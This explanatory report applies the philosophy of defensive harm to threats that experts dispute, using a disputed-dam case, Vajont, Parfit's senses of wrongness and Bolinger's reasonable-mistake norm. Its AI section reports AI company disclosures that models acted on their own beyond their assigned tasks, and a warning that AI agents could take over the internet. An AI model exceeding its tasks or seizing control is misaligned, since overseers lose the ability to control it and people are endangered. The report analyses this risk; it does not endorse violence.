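# Defensive action when experts disagree about whether a threat exists

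## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of defensive harm is the branch of moral philosophy that asks when one person may injure or kill another to stop a grave wrong. Apart from strict pacifists, nearly everyone accepts that a victim may use force against a would-be murderer if nothing less will save her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) starts from that consensus and is mostly about how hard it is to explain. Philosophers usually stipulate the facts of a case, such as that an attacker is attacking or a runaway trolley is rolling. A real defender, meaning anyone who harms or considers harming another person to stop a threat, has only evidence. Sometimes the people best qualified to judge that evidence disagree about whether any threat exists. This report calls such a threat a *contested threat*. The question is what a defender may do to the *target*,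 the person she would have to harm to stop it.

### Disputed Dam

Ana is an engineer at a new dam above a village of 500 people. She has studied the slope over the reservoir and thinks there is a 60% chance that filling the reservoir will destroy the village. Bruno, an equally qualified engineer with the same data, puts the chance at 2%. The gatekeeper has orders to close the gates and let the water rise. Ana can stop the filling only by injuring him.

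The expected death toll from the filling is 300 (0.6 × 500) on Ana's figure and 10 on Bruno's. The disagreement matters even though ten expected deaths sound worse than one injury, because the gatekeeper has a right against injury that a favourable sum does not cancel. If Bruno's figure is the better one, there is also a 98% chance that Ana will injure him and prevent nothing. A rule of acting on expected deaths alone would permit violence to prevent almost any feared disaster, however unlikely, if it was big enough.

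Something close to the first half of the story happened at the Vajont reservoir in the Italian Alps. According to the case study *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*, opinions differed during the first filling on whether the bank along Mount Toc was the site of an ancient rockslide. A local newspaper warned of landslides and faced legal action for spreading false news. Scientific American's *October 9, 1963* lists specialists who warned of a deep-seated slide, including Leopold Müller in 1960. In October 1963, about 350 million cubic yards of rock fell into the reservoir in under 45 seconds, and more than 2,000 people died. Twenty technical staff were in the control centre that night and none survived, which is fair evidence that the people running the dam did not expect the disaster. Vajont shows that the alarmed party can be right, but not how often, because people rarely write case studies of slopes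 that held.

Whether the slope will fail is a separate question from whether Ana has good evidence that it will, so four combinations are possible.

| | Ana's evidence is good | Ana's evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The filling would destroy the village | She injures the gatekeeper and saves 500 people, with good reason | She injures the gatekeeper and saves 500 people by luck |
| The filling would do no harm | She injures a harmless man, with good reason to fear a disaster | She injures a harmless man on a bad guess |

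The literature has an example of each combination. In the Paralysis Case, from the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the threat is real and the evidence is good. An illness will leave you helpless in a week, and an old enemy tells you that he will kill you then. You find the plan in his diary, but the police believe him and not you. *Justifying Harm*, by the philosopher David Rodin (2011), has an example of a real threat and no evidence, in which a gangster walks into a bar to murder a rival, unaware that the rival is about to shoot an innocent man. The standard example of good evidence and no threat is Mistake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from McMahan. A homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison, and the man who rings her doorbell is the murderer's innocent twin. McMahan's discussion of the 2003 invasion of Iraq provides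 an example of no threat and no good evidence, since he holds that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that there was no good reason to think it had.

People judge these cases differently depending on whether they go by the facts, the agent's evidence or her beliefs, three standards that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. Ana can't yet tell whether the slope will fail, and Bruno's estimate also gives her some reason to doubt that her evidence is as good as she thinks.

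Ana can go wrong in two ways: by harming someone harmless, or by failing to stop a real threat. A defender who acts on weaker evidence will injure more harmless people but miss fewer real threats, and no amount of care removes both risks. The two errors may not be equally bad. Compensation can partly make up for a broken arm, but Rodin argues that death is the paradigm of a harm for which nobody can compensate the victim. This supports Ana's case for acting if she would only injure the gatekeeper. If she had to kill the gatekeeper, neither error could be repaired.

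### Rights, liability and the lesser evil

On the standard view, people have strong rights not to be injured or killed, so anyone who defends Ana's use of force must explain how it is consistent with the gatekeeper's right. There are two usual explanations.

One is that the target has no such right in the circumstances. A person is *liable to defensive harm* when, because of what he has done, he lacks the usual right against harm inflicted to stop a threat. The jealous man who is trying to murder his rival is the clear example. If the rival hurts him to stop him, he is not wronged, is owed no compensation and may not fight back.

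The other explanation is a *lesser-evil justification*, which permits harming someone who keeps his right not to be harmed, because harming him prevents much greater harm. In the trolley case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. Because the workman has done nothing to lose his right, a small net gain in lives would not be enough to justify killing him, and many people think compensation is due. In a gentler example from Rodin, a man rushing to save an infant from a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The rescuer acts rightly but still owes the bystander an apology.

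The two justifications also count harms differently. Rodin observes that if fifty villains attack one victim, each of them remains liable, however many of them would die. A villain who is a surgeon with five patients depending on him is no less liable. In a lesser-evil argument, the number of attackers killed and the surgeon's patients would both matter a great deal.

If the slope is sound, the gatekeeper threatens nobody and has lost no right. If Ana is correct, he is about to cause 500 deaths, though in good faith and on the word of a qualified engineer, and philosophers disagree about whether he is liable. Some tie liability to blame, and he is hardly to blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson tied it to causing a violation of someone's rights, which he is about to do. McMahan ties it to moral responsibility for an unjust threat, and on his account much depends on what the gatekeeper could foresee.

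McMahan argues that a careful driver whose car goes out of control towards a pedestrian is liable, because she knew that driving carries a risk and chose to drive. He argues that a man who makes a call on a phone that a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect anything. A gatekeeper who has never heard of Ana's estimate resembles the caller. A gatekeeper who knows of it but trusts Bruno has had more warning than the driver. Rodin disagrees with McMahan about the driver, arguing that she was entitled to impose the small risk of careful driving and, if her brakes simply failed, is not responsible for the collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which sets out both cases, adds that the driver and the caller seem to differ only in degree. So the gatekeeper's liability would be uncertain even if everyone agreed about the slope.

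If he isn't liable, Ana must justify harming him as the lesser evil. Harm to a person who is not liable must be "substantially less than the harm the act would prevent" (*The Limits of Self-Defense*). One injury against 500 deaths easily meets that standard if the deaths are coming, so the argument depends almost entirely on their probability, which Bruno disputes. The argument also weakens quickly as the injury becomes more severe. Rodin finds it extremely difficult to name a real case in which the lesser evil justified intentionally killing or grievously harming a person who was not liable and would otherwise have come to no harm.

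Two further limits apply to any defender. *Necessity* requires her to use the least harmful effective means, where harm to a liable attacker counts for less than harm to an innocent person. If breaking an attacker's arm would save her just as surely, she may not kill him. *Proportionality* requires, in McMahan's deliberately crude first statement in *Proportionate Defense*, that the bad effects of a defensive act "not be excessive in relation to the good". A woman may not kill to avoid a slap, even if killing is the only way to avoid it. McMahan calls the test *narrow* when the harm falls on someone liable to some harm and *wide* when it falls on someone who is not. The wide test is much stricter. In Disputed Dam, necessity is satisfied by stipulation, through the word "only". Actual defenders have to establish that they could not have called a regulator or evacuated the village instead.

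### How a contested threat differs from a visible attacker

McMahan separates three uses of force by their timing. *Defence* repels an attack in progress, *pre-emptive defence* forestalls an imminent one, and *preventive defence* is directed at a threat that is not yet imminent. He then asks why an actual attack should matter so much, given that all defence aims to prevent harm that has not happened yet. The obvious answer is that an actual attack, such as a man running at you with a knife, is compelling evidence that you will be harmed. When a threat is speculative, the defender can't easily know that force is necessary. She also can't easily show that it is proportionate, because she must discount the harm she fears by the chance that it will never happen.

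*Defending Imminence* argues instead that imminence is part of what makes someone an aggressor, and that it separates threats people may resist from merely potential ones. If so, better data about the slope would not be enough to entitle Ana to use force. The Paralysis Case counts against this view, because killing the enemy a week early seems permissible to many people. But the evidence in that case is a confession and a diary, which anyone could read and nearly everyone would interpret the same way.

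Ana's evidence, by contrast, is a theory about how wet clay behaves under load, together with measurements that she has partly taken on trust from others. Rodin claims that one may use lethal force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette with a victim even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. The chance of death in that case is 10%, far below Ana's 60%. But everyone who inspects the revolver gets the same 10%, while two competent people who inspect the slope get 60% and 2%. An estimate that experts dispute may be a worse basis for violence than a lower one that everyone accepts.

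The harm is also remote. Months of filling may pass before the slope moves, if it moves at all, and rain or a decision to lower the water could change the outcome. Rodin gives three reasons for thinking self-defence morally risky: the defender must act fast, her own interests are at stake, and she seldom knows enough to settle who is liable. The first is less of a problem for Ana, who has time to check her model and ask for a third opinion, but this also means she can't use haste to excuse an error. The second applies differently, because she doesn't live in the village but may want to prove her professional judgement right. The third applies far more strongly to her than to someone facing a knife.

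Finally, a visible attack may have a single witness, who must decide alone, but many people can assess a slope. The defender's assessment is one of several, and if she acts and the others do not, she in effect overrules them.

Moral philosophers came late to these problems. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Randall Dipert (2006) examined them for states considering striking first. In *Self-Defense*, Alexander (2011) complained that almost none of the large literature addressed how probable an attack must be before a defender may respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, revised in September 2026, work on uncertainty is growing, but most of the debate still concerns what is permissible given the facts.

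### Why artificial intelligence is a live case

Catastrophe from advanced AI is now the most important contested threat. Alex Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher at Anthropic gives that estimate for the next ten years. At MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), philosophers had already asked how to respond to people who set out to build a technology they themselves acknowledge could be catastrophic.

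Other qualified people are much less alarmed. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays that report's caution that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI "vary widely". According to Computer Weekly's account of the same report, AI systems could not yet cause such a loss of control, and there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. That assessment predates July 2026, when, as Veiga notes, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks they were given. Those disclosures are relevant evidence, but they don't settle the argument, because a system that exceeds its instructions is still far from one that ends humanity, and experts disagree about how far.

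AI shares the difficulties of Disputed Dam and adds two more. First, engineers can study earlier landslides, but there has been no AI catastrophe to check forecasts against. Second, the dam has one gatekeeper, whose injury is certain to stop the filling. Many companies in several countries develop AI, so someone who attacked one researcher or executive would have no comparable reason to think the attack would prevent anything.

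### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a threat exists, whether a particular person is liable for it, and whether a particular defender may act are separate questions, but arguments about defensive violence often treat a yes to one as a yes to the next. *Duty and Liability* (2012) lists four conditions that McMahan sets for liability to lethal attack: the threat would wrongfully harm someone, the target is responsible for creating it, killing him is necessary to avert it, and killing him is proportionate. Different evidence bears on each condition. Geological evidence can help Ana judge the threat from the reservoir, but not what the gatekeeper knew or whether a court would hear her in time.

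A person can pose a real threat without being liable. McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes give him a better than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to isolate the child for life, but holds that those who did so would wrong him, since he has done nothing to lose his rights, and would owe him compensation.

Being responsible for a danger does not by itself make a person liable to violence, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who bears primary responsibility for AI risks, and for most of the risks they named the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it. That kind of responsibility supports regulation and lawsuits, but it is doubtful whether it could ever support more. Rodin describes a health minister whose fraud, committed in full knowledge of the danger, leads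 a hospital to release a violent psychopath. Rodin thinks the psychopath's victim may kill the attacker in self-defence but may not save herself by killing the minister, although the minister is more to blame. McMahan gives more weight to responsibility than Rodin does and less to distance from the harm, and Rodin concedes that trading intuitions about cases is unlikely to settle the matter.

Liability does not guarantee permission. Rodin discusses McMahan's case of 500 soldiers who wrongly imprison ten innocent people. On Rodin's analysis, each soldier may be liable to lethal force, but killing all 500 to free the ten would still be wrong. Permission also depends on what else the defender could do. The law generally doesn't let individuals use preventive force, partly because the police and the courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. In a version of Disputed Dam where a judge could halt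 the filling before the water reached a dangerous level, Ana may not use force against the gatekeeper, even if she is right about the slope and he knows it.

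## Whether permission depends on the facts or on the evidence

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit took an ordinary sense of "wrong", roughly what one mustn't do, and used it to define several others. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out the three that matter here. An act is

- wrong in the *fact-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts;
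- wrong in the *belief-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true;
- wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

An act is permissible in one of these senses if it isn't wrong in that sense. In the magazine's example, a man snatches candy from a baby for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He acts wrongly relative to his beliefs but saves the baby's life. A kinder man sees a warning on the candy, fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby eat it. He does nothing wrong relative to his beliefs, but he acts wrongly relative to his evidence and to the facts.

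In Mistake, the Stanford Encyclopedia's case of a homeowner who shoots a murderer's innocent twin, the shooting is also permissible in one sense but not in another. The top row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change who the caller is or what the homeowner has heard. She shoots the caller in every row.

| Who is at the door, and what she knows | On the facts | On her evidence | On her beliefs |
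|---|---|---|---|
| The harmless twin. She has heard only of the escape and takes him for the murderer | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| The harmless twin. She has also heard that the murderer is back in prison, but it hasn't sunk in | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| The murderer, about to attack. The police have told her to expect the twin, but she panics | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
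| The murderer, about to attack. She believes the police and shoots the supposed twin out of spite | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

The bottom row is awkward for anyone who thinks permission depends on the facts alone. Van der Vossen discusses a similar case in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* (2016), where a defender shoots a killer who seems, on all the evidence, to be an actor playing a part. On a fact-relative view, the shooter is terribly irresponsible and deserves blame, but she has done nothing wrong.

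### A choice that is certain not to be the best

A case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows that following the evidence can't be just the homeowner's best attempt to do what the facts require. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes it in full. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which one will cure him.

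Jill should obviously prescribe A. Suppose a cure is worth 10 points, relief is worth 8 and John's death counts as minus 1,000. B and C then each have an expected value of −495 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000), against about 8 for A. Yet Jill knows that A is not the best drug. She deliberately passes over the only two drugs that could be best, so her choice is not a failed attempt to do what is in fact best.

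Parfit has a similar example, in which floodwater threatens 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts. If the rescuers flood one shaft, they have an even chance of saving everyone or killing everyone. If they flood both, they are sure to save 90, so they ought to flood both. But Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, points out that Parfit's definition doesn't give this answer. The rescuers correctly believe that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, but someone who knew all the facts would never flood both. The definition therefore fails when the evidence supports only a probability.

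Evidence about a contested threat almost never gives decisive reason to believe either that the threat is real or that it isn't. Ana's evidence, for example, gives her no decisive reason to believe that the slope will fail or that it will hold. A workable evidence-relative standard therefore has to specify what a conscientious person may do given the probabilities her evidence supports. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman calls this the agent's "best bet".

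### The case for each standard

The argument for a fact-relative standard starts from the target's rights. Applied to Mistake, it runs:

1. A person keeps his right not to be harmed unless he has done something to lose it.
2. The twin has only rung a doorbell. His brother's crimes and the homeowner's beliefs are not things he has done.
3. So he keeps his right.
4. If he has a right that she not shoot him, she has a duty not to, unless shooting him would prevent something far worse.
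5. Shooting him would prevent nothing.
6. So she may not shoot him, whatever she reasonably believes.

On this view the homeowner's evidence excuses her, which means that she acts wrongly but doesn't deserve blame. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, supports the argument with the example of a villain who points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. Neither of you knows that the gun is empty. If you did know, killing him would plainly be unjustified, and McMahan doubts that your ignorance can make it justified. But in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, he grants that we sometimes tend to call people justified when they act on reasonable but false beliefs.

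The argument for an evidence-relative standard starts from the defender's decision:

1. A standard of permissible action must be one that a conscientious person can use when deciding what to do.
2. In the drug case, a conscientious person chooses an option that she knows is not the best in fact.
3. So what a person ought to do is not always what the facts favour. It is her best bet on the evidence.
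4. Defensive harm is no exception.
5. On the homeowner's evidence, a murderer is about to kill her and only shooting him will save her.
6. So she may shoot.

Jackson defended the first premise by saying that an ethical theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent". Mason also favours an evidence-relative standard but thinks this is a poor argument for it. If Jill reasons badly, she can't guide herself by what a reasonable person would do on her evidence. If the person deciding must be able to use the standard, a belief-relative standard does better, but it would permit violence based on crazy beliefs. Mason also reports a case by Holly Smith in which a doctor knows the worst outcome of each of three treatments but none of the probabilities. A colleague tells the doctor that the treatment with the mildest worst outcome is not the best bet on fuller evidence. The doctor is then in Jill's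 position, because the cautious choice still looks sensible even though he knows that the better-informed standard would rule it out.

The second premise has opponents too. The philosopher Fred Feldman holds that the right act in a case like Jill's is still the one that would turn out best. His view is consistent, but it is hard to believe when the doctor would be taking a 50% chance of killing someone to treat a skin complaint. The evidence-relative argument is a strong account of how to decide, but it doesn't show that the twin has lost any right, because its premises are all about the homeowner.

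Parfit wanted to keep every sense of "wrong", but held that people can ignore the fact-relative sense when deciding what to do. Kiesewetter argues that this doesn't fit with the rest of Parfit's theory, on which only facts give people reasons and false beliefs give them only apparent ones. Suppose you believe that you must run from a poisonous snake to survive, when only standing still will save you. Parfit says that you rationally ought to run but have no reason to. If so, it is unclear why the "ought" that people use in deciding should have any authority over them. Distinguishing the senses prevents confusion, but a defender still has to act on one of them.

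### Whether an innocent man can become liable

Van der Vossen applies the evidence-relative standard to rights as well as to conduct. He argues that the homeowner's evidence determines whether the twin has a right that she not shoot him.

His argument uses a more violent relative of the drug case. A woman has evidence that a man is about to detonate a bomb and kill at least a hundred innocent people. She could stop him by killing him alone, by killing him and five of the innocents, or by killing him and ninety-five of them. She knows how to do the second, but she can't tell the other two options apart and has no time to find out. A blind choice between them would kill 47.5 innocent people on average, so she ought to take the option that is sure to kill five. Van der Vossen then reasons in three steps:

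1. Someone who acts on her best bet does nothing that she ought not to do, so the homeowner may shoot the twin.
2. If the twin had a right that she not shoot him, she would have a duty not to, and shooting him would be something she ought not to do.
3. So he has no such right, and he is liable.

Van der Vossen holds that, in general, a defender may treat someone as liable if she is justified in believing that he is about to do something that would in fact violate rights, or that he has culpably attempted it. He admits that the result is worrying and that he once thought it clearly wrong, but offers the consolation that a bystander with better evidence could still protect the twin. He also accepts that killers who successfully hide the evidence of their crimes would keep their rights against defensive force. He argues that people can gain rights by wrongdoing, as when a man murders a woman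 who has left him her money. The comparison is awkward, since many legal systems refuse to let a murderer inherit from his victim.

Strawser's *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* (2023) also ties liability to evidence, but to the target's rather than the defender's. On his account, a person is liable for an unjust threat only if he violates the norms that apply to him given his own evidence. The twin knows he has only come to use the phone, so he isn't liable. The homeowner isn't liable either, because she is doing what her evidence permits. On van der Vossen's account, each is liable to the other.

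Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reply that van der Vossen's argument fails and that liability depends on the facts, even if permissibility sometimes depends on the evidence. They note that the leading accounts all make liability depend on the facts, whether they base it on causing a threat, on responsibility, on culpability or on failing to respect someone's moral status. They point out that a right can protect its holder even if infringing it is sometimes permissible.

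That last point counts against van der Vossen's second step, and so does his own bomb case. He holds that the woman may kill the five innocents even though they are not liable, so a permissible killing doesn't prove that the victim had no right. Van der Vossen could reply that killing the five saves many more people, whereas in Mistake one person is killed to save one, which only the lack of a right could justify. But the homeowner's permission has a simpler explanation. On her evidence, the man at the door has no right that she not shoot him, and that is enough to make shooting him permissible on her evidence. It doesn't follow that he has no such right in fact. Rights and duties still match, as long as both are fact-relative or both are evidence-relative.

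The philosopher Helen Frowe once defended a combination of this kind, with permission depending on the defender's evidence and liability on the facts. Van der Vossen objected that a right has no practical use if nobody can consult it when deciding, and that the right does not protect the twin from being shot. The second objection is correct, but the first overlooks that the twin's right may determine whether anyone owes him an apology or compensation afterward. *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* (Clark 2025) complicates this reply by distinguishing losing a right from losing standing to complain or claim compensation. Still, Rivera-López and Venezia's position keeps what is plausible in the evidence-relative argument without implying that a man can lose his rights because of a news report about his brother.

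### What people who are not philosophers think

Philosophers on both sides claim the support of common opinion. Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025), in *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*, tested these claims in three preregistered experiments with adults in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The researchers excluded Americans because of the country's permissive gun laws and polarised views on self-defence. In every scenario, an aggressor points a gun at someone and says he will kill them, and the defender kills the aggressor first. The gun is either loaded (a genuine threat) or, unknown to the defender, unloaded (an apparent threat). Participants rated the killing from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible).

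| Scenario | Participants | Versions each person read | Mean rating, genuine threat | Mean rating, apparent threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and abstract | 202 | One | 7.73 | 7.28 |
| One of three detailed stories | 331 | One | 7.64 | 7.43 |
| One of three detailed stories | 350 | Both | 8.07 | 7.46 |

Every average is far above the midpoint of 5, so participants generally thought that the defender could permissibly kill a man with an empty gun. The difference between genuine and apparent threats was statistically significant in the abstract scenario (d = 0.27, a small effect) and among people who read both versions (d = 0.48), but not among people who read a single detailed story (p = .128). People seem to care somewhat whether the gun is loaded, at least when they compare the cases directly, but not enough to call the mistaken killing wrong.

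A fact-relative theorist might suspect that participants said "permissible" when they meant "not to blame". Olsen and colleagues asked about blame separately, and people in a pilot study showed no sign of confusing the two. Olsen and colleagues concede that ordinary people may distinguish permission from excuse differently than philosophers do.

The results count against the claim that common opinion is fact-relative, but McMahan never made that claim about a case like this. He wrote in 2005 that most people would think you are justified in killing the villain with the empty gun. His own explanation is that the villain may be liable because he is culpably trying to kill you, although McMahan thinks the killing is probably only excused. The experiments can't distinguish that explanation from an evidence-relative one, because the aggressor is at fault in every story. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge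 this and suggest a further test, in which a woman with a violent stalker shoots a stranger who runs towards her in a forest at night. That test has not been run, so there is no comparable evidence about the innocent twin.

The gatekeeper at the dam is closer to the twin than to the man with the gun. He has threatened nobody and has done nothing to make Ana think the slope is unstable. The defenders in the experiments also had no equally well-placed colleague telling them that the gun was probably empty. But participants rated the killing as more permissible the more reasonable they found the defender's belief (correlations above 0.4), which suggests that doubts about the belief would lower the ratings.

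### Both standards at the dam

On the fact-relative standard, neither engineer's estimate affects what Ana may do. She may injure the gatekeeper if filling the reservoir would bring down the slope and the conditions of necessity, proportionality, and either liability or lesser evil are also met. If the slope would not come down, she may not, however good her model is. She could therefore have a permission and be unable to know it, so the standard gives her little guidance when she has to decide. She may not find out later either. The homeowner can learn the next morning whom she shot, but if Ana succeeds, the water never rises and nobody discovers whether the slope would have held.

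Under the evidence-relative standard, Ana has to consider what all her evidence supports, including Bruno's estimate, just as a laboratory would have to consider a second laboratory's result. She can't claim that her evidence supports a 60% chance of disaster if she has left out his estimate.

Ana can also be wrong about what the evidence supports. She and Bruno have the same measurements but report very different figures, so at least one of them has misjudged what the measurements show. If the measurements support a figure near 2%, Ana's sincere estimate of 60% makes the injury permissible at most relative to her beliefs. The evidence-relative standard is easier to apply than the fact-relative one, but a conscientious engineer can still misapply it.

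It also matters which evidence counts. Suppose Bruno's report is lying unread in the next office. Van der Vossen leans towards counting only evidence the defender has obtained, which would make Ana's case for force look stronger if she never opens the report. Anyone who adopts this view therefore needs a separate duty to look for contrary evidence when there is time, as there is here because the dam takes months to fill.

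Suppose Ana could also persuade the villagers to leave while the reservoir fills. Like drug A, evacuation is arguably second best whether or not the threat is real. If the slope is sound, evacuation is unnecessary, and if it will fail, stopping the water would save the houses as well as the people. But evacuation avoids both the risk of 500 deaths and the injury to a man who may be harmless. A defender who thinks only about whether the threat is real can easily miss such an option.

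The rival accounts of liability don't help Ana much. Van der Vossen requires her to be justified in believing that the filling will violate the villagers' rights, and a 60% chance is a weak basis for that belief even before she takes account of Bruno. On Strawser's account, a gatekeeper who reasonably relies on a qualified engineer acts as his own evidence allows, so he isn't liable even if the slope is about to fail. Ana would then have to justify injuring him as the lesser evil.

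### Whether being right is enough

Turning out to be right about a doubted threat doesn't make the use of force justified in the evidence-relative sense, though people sometimes argue that it does. Later events can't change what the evidence supported at the time. Mason imagines driving fast through a junction at night without being able to tell whether another car is coming. If the risk of a fatal crash was too high, finding the road empty doesn't make taking that risk acceptable. Van der Vossen reaches the same verdict about the bomb. If the woman takes the risk and happens to kill only the bomber, she still ought not to have done it, and the people whose lives she risked can complain.

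The claim is closer to true in the fact-relative sense, but a real threat does not by itself make a defensive act permissible. Even if Ana is right that the slope will fail, her act is impermissible on the facts if the force she uses is unnecessary or disproportionate.

A collapse would, however, be evidence about Ana's judgement. Suppose an inspector initially thinks Ana's figure and Bruno's are equally likely to be the sound one. A collapse is 30 times as probable on Ana's figure (60%) as on Bruno's (2%), so if the reservoir fills and the slope comes down, he should become about 97% confident in Ana's figure. If the slope holds, his confidence in it should fall to about 29%. A collapse would therefore be a good reason to listen to Ana at the next dam, but it wouldn't change what evidence she had at the first one.

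Suppose that 100 engineers at 100 dams each fear a collapse as Ana does, and that Bruno's 2% is the correct rate. If they all use force, about 98 of them will injure a harmless gatekeeper and about two will prevent a disaster. Those two will have been right about the threat, but their evidence was no better than that of the other 98.

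## Reasonable mistakes and who bears their cost

A defender can reason carefully from good evidence and still injure someone harmless. If the injured person has no claim against the defender, he bears the loss from her mistake. If she owes him compensation, she bears at least part of it. If he is allowed to fight back, she may be injured too. People assign these harms differently from case to case, and the strength of the defender's evidence does not explain the difference.

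### Two mistakes that people judge differently

Bolinger's *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2020) contrasts two cases. In Stalker, Dahlia is walking home alone at night when she notices a man, Alex, following her in the shadows. He stops when she stops and keeps following when she speeds up. When she turns down an alley, he rushes at her, intending only to scare her, and she stuns him with a taser at arm's length. In Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source mistakenly tells Dignitary that Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her. If this is true, she can survive only by disabling him before he attacks. She stuns him when he walks up to shake hands.

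Most people think that Dahlia does not wrong Alex but that Dignitary seriously wrongs Alishan, although nobody could blame her. Bolinger calls an error like Dahlia's a *reasonable mistake*, meaning one that doesn't violate the rights of the person harmed. (Criminal lawyers use similar words for errors that can lead to an acquittal.)

The defender's confidence can't explain the difference between the cases. Suppose Dignitary's source is right 99 times in 100, and 70% of men who behave like Alex go on to attack. Dignitary then has much better grounds for her belief than Dahlia, yet only Dignitary wrongs her target. Her evidence has nothing to do with how Alishan chose to behave, and he could not have known that a handshake would put him in danger.

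The usual accounts of liability explain Testimony easily, since Alishan has done nothing to lose his rights. Stalker is harder to explain. Alex was not going to hurt Dahlia, so stunning him was unnecessary and out of proportion to what he was actually doing. By the ordinary rules, he should have a complaint. McMahan and the philosopher Jonathan Quong deal with such cases by adding a clause about people who are responsible for seeming dangerous. Bolinger tries to justify adding it.

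### Why people owe each other a shared rule

Imagine two women who each meet 50 strangers who look as if they might attack, of whom one will. The first woman stuns all 50. Nobody hurts her, and she injures 49 harmless people. The second waits until she is certain, injures nobody harmless and suffers the one real attack. The woman who cares less about other people's rights is safer. Bolinger's argument starts from this unfairness:

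1. Defenders often can't tell a real attacker from an apparent one in time, so each of them risks both injuring the harmless and failing to stop an attack.
2. If all defenders set their own level of caution, the least scrupulous will be the safest, and everyone will have an incentive to use force quickly. In actual societies, the mistaken force will also fall mostly on groups that others view with suspicion.
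3. That distribution of risk is unjust, and no individual can correct it alone.
4. People who together expose others to an unjust risk owe it to them to act together to correct it. The state also owes its citizens adequate protection of their rights.
5. A shared norm about when defenders may assume aggression can correct the distribution if it is transparent, predictable and fair.
6. Someone who breaks that norm, by behaving in a threatening way that he could easily have avoided, can't demand that others accept extra risk for his sake.
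7. So he has no right against a defender who responds as the norm allows.

A norm is *transparent* if defenders can usually tell whether it lets them act, and *predictable* if well-meaning people can tell which behaviour to avoid. It is *fair* if it distributes the risks of attack and of mistaken force justly and, as far as possible, according to people's own choices.

A norm of following the evidence fails this test. If it required defenders to weigh all the evidence perfectly, no real person could tell what it allowed. If it required them only to go by the evidence they had, their biases would determine who got hurt. Bolinger cites several experiments in which people looking at pictures mistook unarmed Black people for armed ones more often than they did unarmed white people. Alishan would have had no warning under either version of the norm. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence*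 defends the rival view that the reasonable appearance of an attack gives a person a right to respond. This view fits Stalker, but it also excuses Alishan's injury unless "appearance" means something the target has done.

The move from the sixth step to the seventh is the hardest to accept. People who fail to do their part in a shared scheme usually owe money or an apology, and they don't normally lose their protection against violence. Bolinger answers that a norm with exceptions for hidden motives would be useless, because no defender could apply it. That is convincing when a man is running out of the dark and the defender has a second to decide, but much less so when she has months.

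### What counts as a signal of aggression

Under Bolinger's norm, a defender may use force against someone who is in fact liable to it. She may also use force against someone who isn't, provided that

- he has done something that the community recognises as a sign of aggression, which Bolinger calls an *assumptive signal*;
- she has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has none that undermines the signal;
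- everyone in the community knows that this behaviour exposes a person to defensive force (the *publicity* condition);
- every member can typically avoid the behaviour without undue cost (the *burdens* condition);
- the force would be necessary, proportionate and otherwise just if the threat were real.

Bolinger tests the norm on two less clear-cut cases. In Parking Garage, a man called Aston follows a woman through a garage at night because his car is parked just past hers, and he speeds up as she stops to find her keys. The woman stuns him. Bolinger considers this a reasonable mistake, because Aston could have slowed down or taken another route, and should have realised how he looked. In ATM, a Black man called Avon hurries out of the rain into a lobby with a cash machine and reaches for his wallet. A woman who knows the local robbery statistics mistakes the wallet for a gun and stuns him.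 Bolinger holds that the woman wrongs Avon even if the statistics supported her fear, because to avoid alarming her he would have had to stay away from cash machines or hide who he is, which nobody can fairly demand of him.

Bolinger's verdict on Parking Garage is open to doubt. Aston only walked to his car, and many people would think he deserves at least an apology. Alex set out to frighten someone, and perhaps this fault, more than any breach of a norm, is why he can't complain. Bolinger partly allows for this difference. She calls people like Alex and Aston "vulnerable" rather than liable, because a person can lack a right against being harmed and still be allowed to fight back. Whether he may fight back depends partly on how culpable he is, so Aston has a stronger case for doing so than Alex.

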